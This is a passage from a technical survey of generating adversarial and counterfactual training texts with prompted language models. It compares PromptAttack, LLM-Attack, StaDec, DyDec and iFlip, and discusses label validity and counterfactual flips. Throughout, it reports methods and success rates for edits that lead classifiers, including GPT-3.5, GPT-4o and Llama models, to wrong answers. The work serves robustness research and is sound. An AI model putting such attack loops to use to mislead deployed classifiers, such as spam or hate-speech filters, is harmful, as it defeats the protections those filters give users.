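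Some of the successes are debatable. In one example, a reviewer writes that the only excitement came with the closing credits, and adding a smiley makes GPT-3.5 label the review positive. A smiley is some evidence of positive sentiment, so even a two-character edit can make the correct label less clear.

None of the nine edits works well alone, so Xu and colleagues pool them. For each seed, the program tries all nine and, among the results that fool the model, keeps the one with the highest BERTScore. Pooling raised the average success rate on GPT-3.5 to 42.54% without demonstrations and 48.34% with them, about three times the rate of the best single edit. Some of that gain comes from having nine attempts, but if the edits succeeded independently at their average rates, pooling would reach about 60%. The shortfall suggests that several kinds of edit work on the same seeds, while none work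 on others. A training set built this way would contain many variations on the easy seeds unless the researcher limits the number taken from each.

PromptAttack did much better than existing adversarial test sets. AdvGLUE, which was built by attacking BERT-type models, had a success rate of 25.51% on GPT-3.5. The difference is mainly evidence that attacks work better when they are designed for the model being attacked, since AdvGLUE's examples weren't written for GPT-3.5. PromptAttack also took about 2 seconds per seed, compared with 50 for AdvGLUE.

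These rates are now out of date for recent large models. In 2025, Sultana and colleagues ran the pooled version with demonstrations against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, with no fidelity check to reject any of its outputs. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of items in each of five datasets. Their tasks were different (spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news), but small edits such as typos probably yield few failures in recent models, so a researcher who needs training data for such a model will need larger changes. Adversarial training often targets a much smaller classifier, for which the old rates may be a better guide.

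### Limits on the edit, and who chooses the words

PromptAttack leaves the generator to decide which words to change. LLM-Attack, the 2023 method of Wang and colleagues from the first section, takes that decision away from it. A program ranks the words much as TextFooler does, except that it replaces each word with a marker for an unknown word instead of deleting it:

$$I_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_i')$$

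Here $y$ is the correct label, $x$ the original text and $x_i'$ the text without its $i$-th word. Wang and colleagues prompt the model for 15 synonyms of each high-scoring word, ranked by how well each preserves the sentence's meaning. They chose 15 after trying several numbers on 50 film reviews.

The program also enforces the limits. It changes at most 40% of the words, and it skips names and pronouns because swapping them tends to change the facts or break the grammar. Like TextFooler, it checks part of speech and sentence similarity.

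Older attacks succeed less often under the same limits. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 98.7% to 76.0% and BAE's fell from 67.5% to 36.4%, while LLM-Attack reached 53.7%. On Yelp reviews, the rates under equal limits were 66.2% for TextFooler, 42.3% for LLM-Attack and 21.4% for BAE. Human evaluators found LLM-Attack's synonyms more valid than those of either older attack, so its lower success rate than TextFooler's may be acceptable for generating training data.

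Telling the model in the prompt how much it may change a sentence is less reliable than enforcing the limit in code. Removing the fidelity check raised PromptAttack's pooled success rate from 48.34% to 59.15% on GPT-3.5 and from 40.08% to 72.63% on Llama2-7B. Many of the sentences that fooled the models had changed more than the check allows.

### Stating the label

In every prompt, Xu and colleagues give the correct label and the wrong label they want the target model to choose. They vary the edit and the demonstrations but always include both labels, so their results don't show how much the labels contribute.

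An earlier method used only a false label. In *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) blanked out 15% of the words in a text and had BERT fill the gaps. Before a favourable film review they placed the sentence "It is a bad movie" to make BERT's choices more negative, then removed it afterwards. They used a dictionary of antonyms to keep BERT from reversing the meaning outright. The method fooled a BERT classifier on 43% of short film reviews and 66% of SNLI items. After they trained the gap-filling model on a few known adversarial examples, the rates rose to 55% and 84%, but the text became less fluent. The need for the antonym dictionary points to a danger of naming a wrong label in the prompt, which is that the more the label influences the new text, the more likely it is to be correct for that text.

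Other researchers leave the wrong label out of the prompt and ask only for a certain kind of text. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023), the prompt gives a type of text and a label, such as a movie review with positive sentiment, and GPT-3 writes one from scratch. Kazoom and colleagues' prompts work the same way. These prompts don't push the generator away from the requested label, but the texts fool the target model only by chance, so the program has to generate many and discard most.

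### How many demonstrations, and which ones

Adding demonstrations to the prompt raised PromptAttack's pooled success rate with GPT-3.5 from 42.54% to 48.34%, but lowered it with Llama2-7B from 50.82% to 40.08% and with Llama2-13B from 63.20% to 61.80%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller models understand the demonstrations less well.

Before the fidelity check, demonstrations barely changed the success rate, which went from 59.90% to 59.15% on GPT-3.5 and from 71.73% to 72.63% on Llama2-7B. They instead changed how many of the successful sentences passed the check, by making GPT-3.5's edits more faithful and Llama2-7B's less faithful.

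Most of the gain on GPT-3.5 also comes from one dataset. The pooled rate rose by 19 points on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and by an average of 3 points on the other five datasets. The gap is wider for changes of syntax, where demonstrations raised the success rate on SST-2 from 17.55% to 48.87% but left the average of the other five at 10.6%. For the three word-level edits, demonstrations helped on all six datasets, though usually by only a few points.

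*Use Random Selection for Now* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing the examples shown in the prompt, judged by the accuracy of a classifier trained on the output. The researchers sampled 20 seeds per label from seven datasets, including MNLI. Three generators with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral) wrote five new texts for each seed, either as paraphrases or from scratch. The prompts contained five demonstrations per label, and the researchers tried eight ways of choosing them. These included the examples most similar to the seed, the least similar, those a classifier finds hardest to learn, and the most dissimilar of a batch the generator had written itself. The two baselines were random demonstrations and none at all. The researchers repeated everything with three random samples of seeds, which makes 63 combinations of dataset, generator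 and sample, and trained RoBERTa-base ten times on each resulting training set.

This is how often some of the methods gave the best classifier:

| Demonstrations | Test data from the same dataset | Test data from a different source |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 6 |
| Most similar | 16 | 7 |
| Dissimilar texts by the generator | 6 | 14 |
| Hardest to learn | 3 | 7 |
| None | 0 | 10 |

If all ten methods of choosing examples were equally good, each would win about six times by chance. Random choice won far more often than that when the test data came from the same dataset, and it takes no extra work. Choosing similar examples won 16 times, 9 of them by a significant margin over both baselines, but 13 of the wins came on three of the seven datasets. The generator's own dissimilar texts were the best choice for data from a different source, but only 6 of their 14 wins were significant. A count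 of wins also doesn't show how large they were, and averaged over all cases, the elaborate methods improved results little or made them worse.

The second column is more relevant for adversarial training, since adversarial test data differs from the training data by design. Prompts without demonstrations won ten times in that column and never in the first. Cegin and colleagues suggest that demonstrations bias the generator towards the dataset they come from. This fits Kazoom and colleagues' results with different numbers of demonstrations, in which SNLI accuracy rose only when the prompt contained SNLI examples, while most of the gain on MultiNLI came without any.

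Cegin and colleagues used small generators and few seeds, and they didn't check the labels of the generated texts. They also used plain augmentation, with no step that involves a target model. Their study is still good evidence against spending much effort on choosing demonstrations for a task like sentiment classification. The evidence is less clear for NLI, because on MNLI the generator's own dissimilar texts worked best in 7 of 18 cases and random choice worked best in 4.

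### Asking for variety

If a program sends the same prompt many times, the results can resemble one another. In an earlier experiment, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, borrowed three remedies from crowdsourcing, where paid writers have the same problem. All three start from a first round of ordinary paraphrases and change the prompt for the second round:

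- *Taboo words* are the three words most typical of a label in the first round, and the prompt forbids them.
- *Hints* are the most unusual paraphrases of the same seed, which the prompt shows as examples.
- *Chaining* uses the most unusual paraphrases as new seeds.

For the battery review, "scratches" might become a taboo word. A hint might be an oddly worded paraphrase from the first round, such as "All-day battery, shame about how little the screen can take."

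Researchers had five generators, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, paraphrase texts from six datasets, then trained a BERT-large and a Mistral-7B classifier on the results. Compared with plain paraphrasing, taboo words enlarged the vocabulary in all 30 combinations of generator and dataset, by between 2% and 10%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Taboo words made the Mistral classifier significantly better in 9 combinations and worse in 2, and the BERT classifier better in 1 and worse in 3.

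Hints did little for vocabulary but more for accuracy. The Mistral classifier was significantly better in 14 of the 30 comparisons, with relative gains in mean accuracy of 1% to 11%. For BERT the gains were 0.6% to 2.5% and seldom significant. Results also varied less from run to run with hints. Replacing the unusual paraphrases with random ones from the first round usually made the hints less useful, so choosing unusual ones seems to matter. Chaining made no consistent difference.

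When hints and taboo words were combined in one prompt, the BERT classifier was significantly worse than with plain paraphrasing in 5 comparisons and better in none. Cegin and colleagues think the longer instructions were too hard to follow in one step and suggest splitting them into a sequence of prompts. In the seven-line prompt above, each added condition may likewise weaken the others.

A larger vocabulary didn't produce a better classifier here, so choosing prompts by their number of distinct words may be a mistake. Cegin and colleagues also read half of the generated texts and found none whose meaning or label had changed. Keeping both intact is easier with these prompts than in adversarial generation, because they asked only for paraphrases, not for text that leads a model to a wrong answer.

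### Sampling temperature

A language model gives every possible next word a score and then draws one at random. The temperature $T$ determines how much the scores matter:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the score of word $w$, and the sum runs over all words $v$. If "easily" scores one point higher than "readily", it is 28 times as likely at a temperature of 0.3, but only about twice as likely at 1.3. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the word with the highest score. Wang and colleagues used this setting in LLM-Attack because they wanted stable lists of synonyms.

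Chung and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate training texts for eight classification tasks at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3, then trained BERT classifiers on them. Most training sets had 5,600 generated texts. Raising the temperature made the texts more varied, as measured by the average distance between their embeddings, but made the labels less accurate. Lowering the scores of the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the generator had used most increased variety and reduced label accuracy even more. Each method improved the classifiers when used alone, but using both was no better than using a high temperature. Giving the generator 18 real examples to draw on improved both the labels and the classifiers.

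With both methods at full strength, correcting every wrong label raised the classifiers' accuracy by 14.4 points. Most of the benefit of variety therefore depended on correcting the labels. Across all the settings, classifier accuracy rose with label accuracy, variety, and similarity to real data.

Newer sampling methods are designed to reduce this trade-off. *Control the Temperature* (2025) describes a classifier that estimates the risk of sampling. On exam questions in law, philosophy, history and psychology, the method kept quality higher at high temperatures than min-p, a common rule that excludes words far less likely than the most likely one. Its overall advantage was slight, and exam questions don't test how well it works for writing labelled training texts.

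### Output format

Format instructions matter because a program has to read every answer. The prompt for LLM-Attack requires a numbered list of synonyms without the sentences that contain them, and a similarity check catches answers that include other text. Sultana and colleagues had to add a step to remove the explanations that Llama-3-70B attached to its answers. In Cegin and colleagues' experiment with hints and taboo words, about 1% of the paraphrases from the open models were empty or garbled. For GPT-4, the share was about 5% at worst, mostly under chaining.

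These reports cover what went wrong under a given format, but none of the experiments compares formats. A short trial with the chosen generator is therefore a better guide than the literature.

### Feedback from the target model

All the prompts so far are written before the target model is given any text. Sultana and colleagues built two systems that revise the text after each failed attempt, and they differ in how much feedback the generator gets. In StaDec, a language model rewrites the seed and is then told only whether the target got the rewrite wrong and whether the rewrite is still similar enough to the seed. DyDec adds the explanations described in the previous section, which another model turns into instructions for the next rewrite.

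The table gives the success rates in per cent when GPT-4o plays every role, including the target:

| Dataset | PromptAttack | StaDec | DyDec |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 1.00 | 25.25 | 51.51 |
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 92.00 | 96.81 |
| Toxic comments | 0.00 | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| False news | 1.15 | 63.10 | 65.48 |
| Spam, second dataset | 0.00 | 44.06 | 47.36 |

The explanations doubled the success rate on one dataset and added at most five points on the others, but they raised the cost per input from 1.5 cents to 7. A fair share of attempts succeeded in the first round, before any feedback, so part of the lead over PromptAttack comes from giving the model more freedom in its first rewrite. For someone who needs thousands of training examples, StaDec looks like better value on most of these tasks.

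The success rates depend heavily on the model that scores similarity. With Llama-3-70B in every role, StaDec beat DyDec on both spam datasets, by 73.96% to 63.54% and by 75.42% to 61.28%. But when Sultana and colleagues read StaDec's texts, they found that many were much shorter than the seeds and kept only fragments of them, though Llama had rated them as similar. Llama scored every pair either 1 to 2 or 6 and above, so its scores were close to a yes-or-no answer. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the scorer, with a threshold of 7.

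They also had GPT-4o write adversarial examples targeting Llama-3-70B. Success rates were within about five points of the DyDec column on four of the five datasets, and 22 points lower on toxic comments. This suggests that the choice of generator matters at least as much as the choice of target, which helps researchers who want to train several models on one set of examples.

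## Altered meaning and wrong labels

A generated text enters the training set with an intended label, and the example is valid if that label is true. Let $x'$ be the generated text, $\tilde{y}$ its intended label and $y^*(x')$ the label that careful readers would agree on under the task's guidelines. The example is valid if and only if

$$\tilde{y} = y^*(x').$$

The seed matters even though it doesn't appear in this condition, because most procedures set $\tilde{y}$ by copying or flipping the seed's label.

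### Meaning and label can change separately

The battery review, "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches easily", is negative about the screen. The table shows three rewrites of it and whether each procedure labels them correctly.

| Rewrite | Meaning | True label | Copied label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The battery lasts all day, and the screen hardly ever scratches." | changed | positive | wrong | right |
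| "The battery lasts all day, but the screen cracked within a week." | changed | negative | right | wrong |
| "You get a full day out of the battery, though it takes very little to scratch the screen." | kept | negative | right | wrong |

Adversarial training copies the seed sentence's label to each rewrite, and the loss depends only on the new text and that label. A rewrite that changes the seed's meaning is therefore harmful only if the label no longer fits. Suppose a language model rewrites a negative product review. If a rewrite says the screen "hardly ever scratches", training on it with the label "negative" teaches the classifier something false. If another rewrite invents a cracked screen, it fails as a paraphrase but is still a sound training example, because a cracked screen is a complaint.

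A change of meaning is more likely to change the label in tasks where the label depends on more of the text. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the sentiment towards a product's screen depends on one clause of the review, so a generator can garble the rest without making the label wrong. An NLI label can depend on any word of a short hypothesis, and in question answering the label is often a single fact from the passage.

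Dyrmishi and colleagues measured validity and preservation of meaning with separate questions. Participants first labeled a text shown alone, which tested validity. Later they saw other altered texts beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how much of the meaning had survived. A researcher who filters only on the meaning ratings will throw away valid examples such as the cracked-screen sentence.

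Some generated texts have no true label. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that 7% of an attack's texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The 63% isn't a rate of wrong labels, because a false claim can change in meaning and still be false. The nonsense texts would add noise to training data under any label. The attack replaced words with a language model's guesses, which fit the sentence but can be antonyms of the original words. It also deleted words, which probably caused much of the nonsense.

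### Hedges, negation, numbers and irony

The argument so far assumes that readers agree on the true label, but they may not when an edit adds a hedge. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great". The reviewer no longer vouches for the film, and Balashankar et al. count the label as changed. If the only labels were "positive" and "negative", some readers would probably still choose "positive".

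A rewriter can weaken a statement with small changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of how language models shift the certainty of what they rewrite, uses a prompt that forbids the model to put one protected sentence in quotation marks, attribute it to someone else, open it with a conditional, or add a disclaimer. Rewriting a reviewer's complaint as "Some buyers find that the screen scratches easily" would break the rule against attribution. It would also turn the complaint into hearsay, making its sentiment label debatable.

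People also disagree about whether a rewrite has changed the original meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that language models seldom changed the meaning of the claims they polished, but disagreed about which claims had changed. A low average rate of altered meaning therefore does little to help decide which examples to delete.

Adding a negation reverses a label only if it negates the part of the text that the label depends on. If the label is the sentiment about a laptop's screen, "The battery doesn't last all day, and the screen scratches easily" is still negative despite the added negation. A rule that always copies the original label would get this example right but mislabel "the screen doesn't scratch easily", while a rule that flips the label at every negation would get only the second example right.

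Numbers rarely affect sentiment labels but often determine NLI labels. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example whose premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", but changing "two" to "three" makes the hypothesis a contradiction. Label changes caused by rounding are harder to notice. The premise "The battery lasted 11 hours" entails "The battery lasted more than ten hours", but a generator might paraphrase the premise as "The battery lasted about ten hours". Most people would accept that as a fair summary, but it changes the label to neutral.

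Paraphrases of ironic text can fail in the opposite way, by keeping the literal meaning and losing the irony. For example, a negative review might say, "Love how the screen scratches if you so much as look at it." A literal paraphrase is "I really like that the screen picks up scratches at a glance", which sounds like odd but sincere praise. A word-by-word similarity measure would still rate it highly. If the generator adds its own irony, as in "Great screen, if you collect scratches", the result is a good adversarial example, because the label stays negative and the word "great" may well mislead a weak classifier. However, a similarity filter might reject it.

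Language models also change the tone of a text when nobody asks them to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and model revisions of essays about self-driving cars, using a dictionary that links words to emotions. Human edits typically changed each emotion by less than 5%. The models' revisions raised positive sentiment by 37% to 54% and negative sentiment by 24% to 38%, and one revision removed all mention of the drawbacks of self-driving cars. A plain complaint would probably still read as negative after such a revision, but a mild one such as "the screen could be tougher" might not.

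### What wrong labels cost

*FlipDA* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence that wrong labels cause much of the harm from failed data augmentation. The evidence came from programs that edit individual words, not from prompted language models. In one example, the premise mentions naval installations on Lake Titicaca and entails the hypothesis "Lake Titicaca has a naval installation". A program that swaps words for their neighbours in embedding space changed the lake in the hypothesis to Lake Havasu. The premise doesn't mention Lake Havasu, so the label should have become "not entailment", but the program kept the old one. Another program, EDA, deleted the word "rabies" from a premise whose hypothesis was that a case of rabies had been confirmed.

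To test how much such errors matter, Zhou and colleagues trained two large pretrained models, ALBERT and DeBERTa, on 32 examples from RTE, an NLI dataset with two labels. They added EDA's output, then repaired it by hand in two ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 61.40 | 81.95 |
| With EDA's texts | 58.33 | 77.38 |
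| With EDA's texts, mislabelled ones replaced by the originals | 59.39 | 80.75 |
| With EDA's texts, wrong labels corrected | 61.07 | 83.39 |

EDA lowered ALBERT's score by 3.07 points, and correcting the labels restored 2.74 of them. DeBERTa scored higher with the corrected data than with no augmentation. The second and fourth rows differ only in their labels, so the wrong labels caused most of the loss. Correcting a label also worked better than discarding the text, which suggests that mislabelled rewrites are useful examples once their labels are corrected.

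The experiment used only 32 seeds, so each wrong label has a large effect on the result. Zhou and colleagues decided by hand which labels were wrong, and they always marked incomprehensible texts "not entailment". They describe the result as an illustration of the idea behind their method, not as proof of it.

One safeguard is to have a second model check every rewrite. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4o remove misleading cues from texts while keeping the labels. Qwen3-32B judged whether each edit had kept the label. When it rejected an edit, GPT-4o tried again with comments on its rejected attempts.

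Label errors in NLI tend to go in one direction, since almost any careless change can break an entailment and few changes create one.

Consistent labelling errors do more damage than random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tests this on a task with twelve topics and 2,818 training texts. With 20% of the labels changed at random, a fine-tuned text encoder called Laya lost 3.4 points of accuracy. It lost 7.4 points when the same share of labels was changed but each topic was always replaced with the same similar topic. A simpler classifier based on word counts lost 6.9 points with random changes and 10.1 with consistent ones. With 40% of the labels changed, it lost 19.5 and 35.1 points respectively. Random errors partly cancel out, but the model learns a consistent error as if it were a rule. The Laya figures come from one training run per setting.

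Adversarial generation also increases the share of mislabelled texts, because keeping the target model's failures means keeping most of the mislabelled texts. Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 reviews, 100 of them with a wrong intended label, and that the target model classifies 90% of all texts correctly. It fails on 90 of the 900 valid reviews. It also gives the true label to 90 of the 100 mislabelled reviews, and these count as failures because the true label differs from the intended one. The procedure keeps 180 texts, half of them mislabelled. An error rate that is tolerable in plain augmentation can therefore ruin an adversarial training set.

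### When the label is supposed to change

Adversarial training can harm a model even when all the labels are correct, if every example keeps its seed's label. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish two kinds of failure. A fickle model changes its answer when the true label hasn't changed, and an obstinate model keeps its answer when the true label has changed. They found that standard adversarial training, which targets fickleness, can make a model more obstinate in NLI and paraphrase detection. After training on many edits to the battery review that don't change its label, a model may also learn to ignore the edit from "easily" to "rarely".

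Counterfactual examples are meant to prevent this. They carry a flipped label, so the first rewrite in the table above would be a valid counterfactual and the other two would be mislabelled. The typical mistake is to change the text too little, so that the original label still applies.

Zhou and colleagues first tested counterfactuals that they wrote by hand. On RTE, adding them raised accuracy from 68.11% to 76.05%, while adding hand-written examples that kept their original labels gave 67.63%. The counterfactuals also helped on two of the other four tasks and made little difference on the remaining two. FlipDA, their automatic method, uses a language model to fill in blanks in the seed example and a classifier to label the results. For each new label, it keeps the text that the classifier labels most confidently. This raised DeBERTa's average score over eight tasks from 77.36 to 80.23.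 But because FlipDA selects texts that the classifier already labels confidently, it isn't a way to find the classifier's mistakes.

#### Edits by people and by models

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared counterfactuals written by people with those generated by Polyjuice (a fine-tuned GPT-2), Flan-T5 and ChatGPT for detecting sexism and hate speech. In the seed sentence "Men are more willing to take risks than women", Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less". The new sentence still generalises about the sexes, but its intended label was "not sexist".

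Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each generator for each task without looking at the seeds. The label had failed to flip in 57% of the edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech. ChatGPT's failure rates were only 14% and 42%, so Polyjuice and Flan-T5 must have failed about 80% of the time. One reason is that they changed so little. On hate speech, they changed fewer than 3 tokens on average, while people changed 6.7. ChatGPT changed 14.5, far more than a minimal edit needs.

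Sen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on original texts mixed with edits from each source, without correcting the labels of the automatic edits. On hate speech from other datasets, human edits helped most and ChatGPT's came second. On sexism, a mixture of human and model edits worked best. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results on other datasets. The comparison somewhat favours human edits, because earlier researchers had checked them and removed bad ones.

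ChatGPT's edits made up half of the hate-speech training set, so a failure rate of 42% would make about a fifth of the set's labels wrong. Surprisingly, the classifier still did better on other datasets than one trained only on original texts. The correct flips may have helped it more than the wrong ones hurt it, or the researchers may have judged hatefulness more strictly than the people who labelled the test sets.

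Newer models have the same problem. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 people label counterfactuals that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote under two prompting methods. Depending on the model and method, 42% to 73% of the edits flipped the label in sentiment classification, and 62% to 87% did in news classification. Larger models weren't consistently better. In NLI, every edit in the sample changed the label, which fits the observation that nearly any change breaks an entailment. However, the paper counts any change of label as a flip, and with three labels, an edit meant to produce a contradiction may produce a neutral pair instead.

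Judge models were also a poor substitute for the human readers. Even the best one differed from them by 22.78 points on average.

### Predicting whether the label flipped

Instead of assuming that an edit flips the label, Balashankar and colleagues trained a model to predict the new label. Their generator is Polyjuice, which offers eight kinds of edit, such as negation, changes of quantity and deletion. The method has four steps:

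1. Generate counterfactuals, favouring those that the labelling model is least sure about.
2. Have people label a tenth of them.
3. Train a second classifier, $h$, on the labelled tenth.
4. Use $h$ to label the rest, then train the target model $f$ on all of them.

The second classifier works on pairs. It predicts the new label $y'$ from

$$y' = h\big(x,\; x',\; y,\; f(x),\; f(x')\big),$$

where $x$ is the seed, $y$ its label and $x'$ the edited text. A classifier that sees only "This movie was supposed to be amazing" may focus on "amazing" and answer "positive". The pair shows $h$ that the only difference from a positive review is "supposed to be", and a few labelled examples can teach it that this phrase often reverses the verdict. The predictions $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ help because $h$ can also learn where $f$ tends to go wrong.

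To measure uncertainty, the method runs the classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off. It looks for texts on which the individual runs give fairly confident but conflicting predictions, so that the averaged prediction is uncertain. Human labels are most useful for these texts.

The main test used 1,000 counterfactuals of short film reviews, 100 of which had human labels. The table shows the target model's error rate (%) on two kinds of edit and on reviews from two other sources.

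| How the edits got their labels | Negation edits | Quantity edits | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 19.12 | 18.10 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Fixed rule | 14.62 | 4.82 | 15.9 | 21.5 |
| The target model's own prediction | 12.96 | 4.15 | 15.8 | 20.5 |
| The 100 human labels only | 4.53 | 3.53 | – | – |
| Human labels and pairwise classifier | 2.20 | 1.81 | 10.4 | 12.9 |

The fixed rule reverses the seed's label for negation edits and copies it for all others. It did worst on negation edits, which suggests that negation is too irregular for any fixed rule. On Yelp and Amazon reviews, training with the rule's labels did slightly worse than training without counterfactuals. Training with the pairwise classifier's labels came close to training on each source's own data, which gave error rates of 10.0% and 11.7%.

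Most of the improvement on edited texts came from the 100 human labels, which alone cut the error on negation from 19.12% to 4.53%. The pairwise classifier then halved the remaining error. The edited test texts are easier to classify because they come from the same generator as the training texts. When Balashankar and colleagues trained both classifiers without one kind of edit, the error on that kind rose to between 5% and 13%. They didn't report how many of the pairwise classifier's labels were correct, so the evidence for its accuracy is indirect.

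### Revising the text until the prediction flips

Polyjuice produces an edit in one pass. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, January 2026) presents iFlip, which can revise its edits. A language model edits the seed towards a chosen label, and a BERT classifier labels the result. If the two labels differ, the generator gets feedback and revises its edit, up to five times, stopping when they match. The feedback can be BERT's confidence in its label, a list of the words that influenced it most, or the generator's own written criticism.

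Wang, Wang and Feldhus compare this with FIZLE, which uses a single prompt, and with Causal What-Ifs, in which the generator revises its work without outside feedback. The table gives results with OLMo2-7B as the generator. The flip rate is the percentage of edits that change BERT's answer. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts a text, and a lower value suggests more fluent text. The SNLI edits change only the hypothesis.

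| Method | Flips: film reviews | Flips: news | Flips: SNLI | Perplexity: film reviews | Perplexity: news | Perplexity: SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 58.5 | 30.8 | 40.4 | 38.71 | 77.38 | 74.15 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 89.0 | 40.0 | 48.7 | 37.97 | 37.54 | 35.56 |
| iFlip, written criticism | 98.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 36.47 | 44.73 | 43.81 |

Across all settings, iFlip's flip rates were on average 78.8% higher than the baselines' in relative terms, and its texts were about 5% less similar to their seeds. Most of the gain seems to come from trying repeatedly and stopping at the first success. The same loop without feedback reached flip rates of 96.4% on film reviews, 74.2% on news and 77.8% on SNLI hypotheses, nearly the same as with written criticism. Feedback helped clearly only when the generator edited SNLI premises.

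The paper calls an edit "valid" when it flips BERT's prediction, which differs from the definition above. If the generator makes a small change that fools BERT but leaves the true label alone, the program accepts this adversarial example as a counterfactual and gives it the wrong label. Each extra round gives the generator another chance to do this. Some of the flips seem to be specific to BERT. With confidence feedback, 78.4% of the news edits flipped BERT's answer but only 55.2% flipped RoBERTa's, although FIZLE's rate also fell, from 30.8% to 23.6%. On film reviews, most edits that flipped BERT's answer also flipped RoBERTa's.

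The effect on training also depends on the task. Wang, Wang and Feldhus trained a classifier on original texts plus counterfactuals and tested it on ordinary texts and on counterfactuals written by people. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Added counterfactuals | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, edited by people | SNLI, ordinary | SNLI, edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.93 | 50.09 | 40.87 | 33.85 |
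| Written by people | 92.73 | 91.26 | 58.40 | 56.95 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 91.87 | 84.45 | 36.40 | 33.22 |
| iFlip, word importance (SHAP) | 91.33 | 90.30 | 40.33 | 35.83 |
| iFlip, confidence | 87.93 | 71.09 | 44.13 | 36.88 |
| iFlip, written criticism | 90.73 | 71.97 | 37.47 | 33.79 |

On film reviews, iFlip's best counterfactuals were almost as good as people's. The paper calls the overall advantage of human edits marginal, but on SNLI they added 17.5 points on ordinary texts, while the best of the three iFlip versions added 3.3. Wrong labels would explain the difference, because BERT predicts the sentiment of a film review much more reliably than whether one sentence follows from another. Nobody checked the labels, so this remains a guess. The SNLI classifier also started close to the 33% expected from guessing, but it still learned from the human edits. The flip rate was a poor measure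 of usefulness, since written criticism flipped BERT's answer on 77% of SNLI hypotheses and the resulting data made the classifier worse.

### Correct flips that still don't help

A correctly labeled counterfactual can still teach a model too narrow a lesson. Joshi and He explain this with a simple linear model. They call the features that determine a text's label, such as its verbs and numbers, robust. Spurious features only correlate with the label in the training data. An ideal counterfactual changes all the robust features and none of the spurious ones. Each spurious feature then appears equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it.

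If the editor changes only the verb, the same thing happens to the numbers. They appear unchanged beside both labels, so the model learns to ignore them as well, although they matter. Joshi and He proved that training on such partial edits can be worse than using no counterfactuals. Let $\mu_r$ be a vector for the strength of all the robust features together, scaled to length 1, and $\mu_{r1}$ the part of it that belongs to the edited ones. With spurious features of the same total strength, counterfactuals do harm if

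$$\lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.767.$$

In this model, the edits have to cover about three-quarters of the robust signal before they help. Real language isn't linear, so the figure isn't a reliable guide to real data.

In one experiment with SNLI counterfactuals written by people, training on one kind of edit helped RoBERTa on new edits of that kind but hurt it on other kinds. After training on 1,400 edits that only insert words, RoBERTa scored 79.30% on new insertions, compared with 74.94% after training on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. But it scored 67.83% on edits that replace single words, compared with 75.16%, and 55.00% on negation edits, compared with 69.25%. The counterfactuals also strengthened two of the shortcuts they were meant to remove: treating negation words as a sign of contradiction and shared words as a sign of entailment.

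Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more kinds of edit in a training set of fixed size. Each PromptAttack-style prompt specifies only one kind of edit, so a researcher who uses such prompts to write counterfactuals needs several different ones, even if one of them flips the label every time.

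## Departure from instructions and demonstrations

A generated text can be fluent and correctly labelled and still be the wrong kind of perturbation. Suppose a prompt asks for a change of syntax, but the generator only replaces "easily" with "readily" in the battery review. The review is still negative about the screen, so the example is valid. But the researcher records it as a change of syntax, and so overestimates how many such changes the training set contains.

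A model departs from its prompt when the text it generates lacks the change named in the instruction or shown in the demonstrations. The table gives invented outputs for the seed "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches easily."

| The prompt asks for | The generator returns | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A change of syntax | "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches easily." | The seed came back unchanged |
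| One synonym | "I get a full day from each charge, but the display marks at the slightest touch." | Far too much changed |
| A change of syntax | "The battery lasts all day, but the screen scratches readily." | An easy word swap replaced the requested edit |
| Typos in two words | "The battery lasts all day; however, the screen scratches easily." | The text is tidier, not worse |
| A paraphrase, with a demonstration about a strap that broke in a week | "It took the screen a week to scratch, but the battery is great." | Content came from the demonstration |
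| A paraphrase | "Sorry to hear that! A screen protector should help." | The generator answered the review |

Everything here except the shop's reply is negative about the screen, so judge models that check only the label would accept it.

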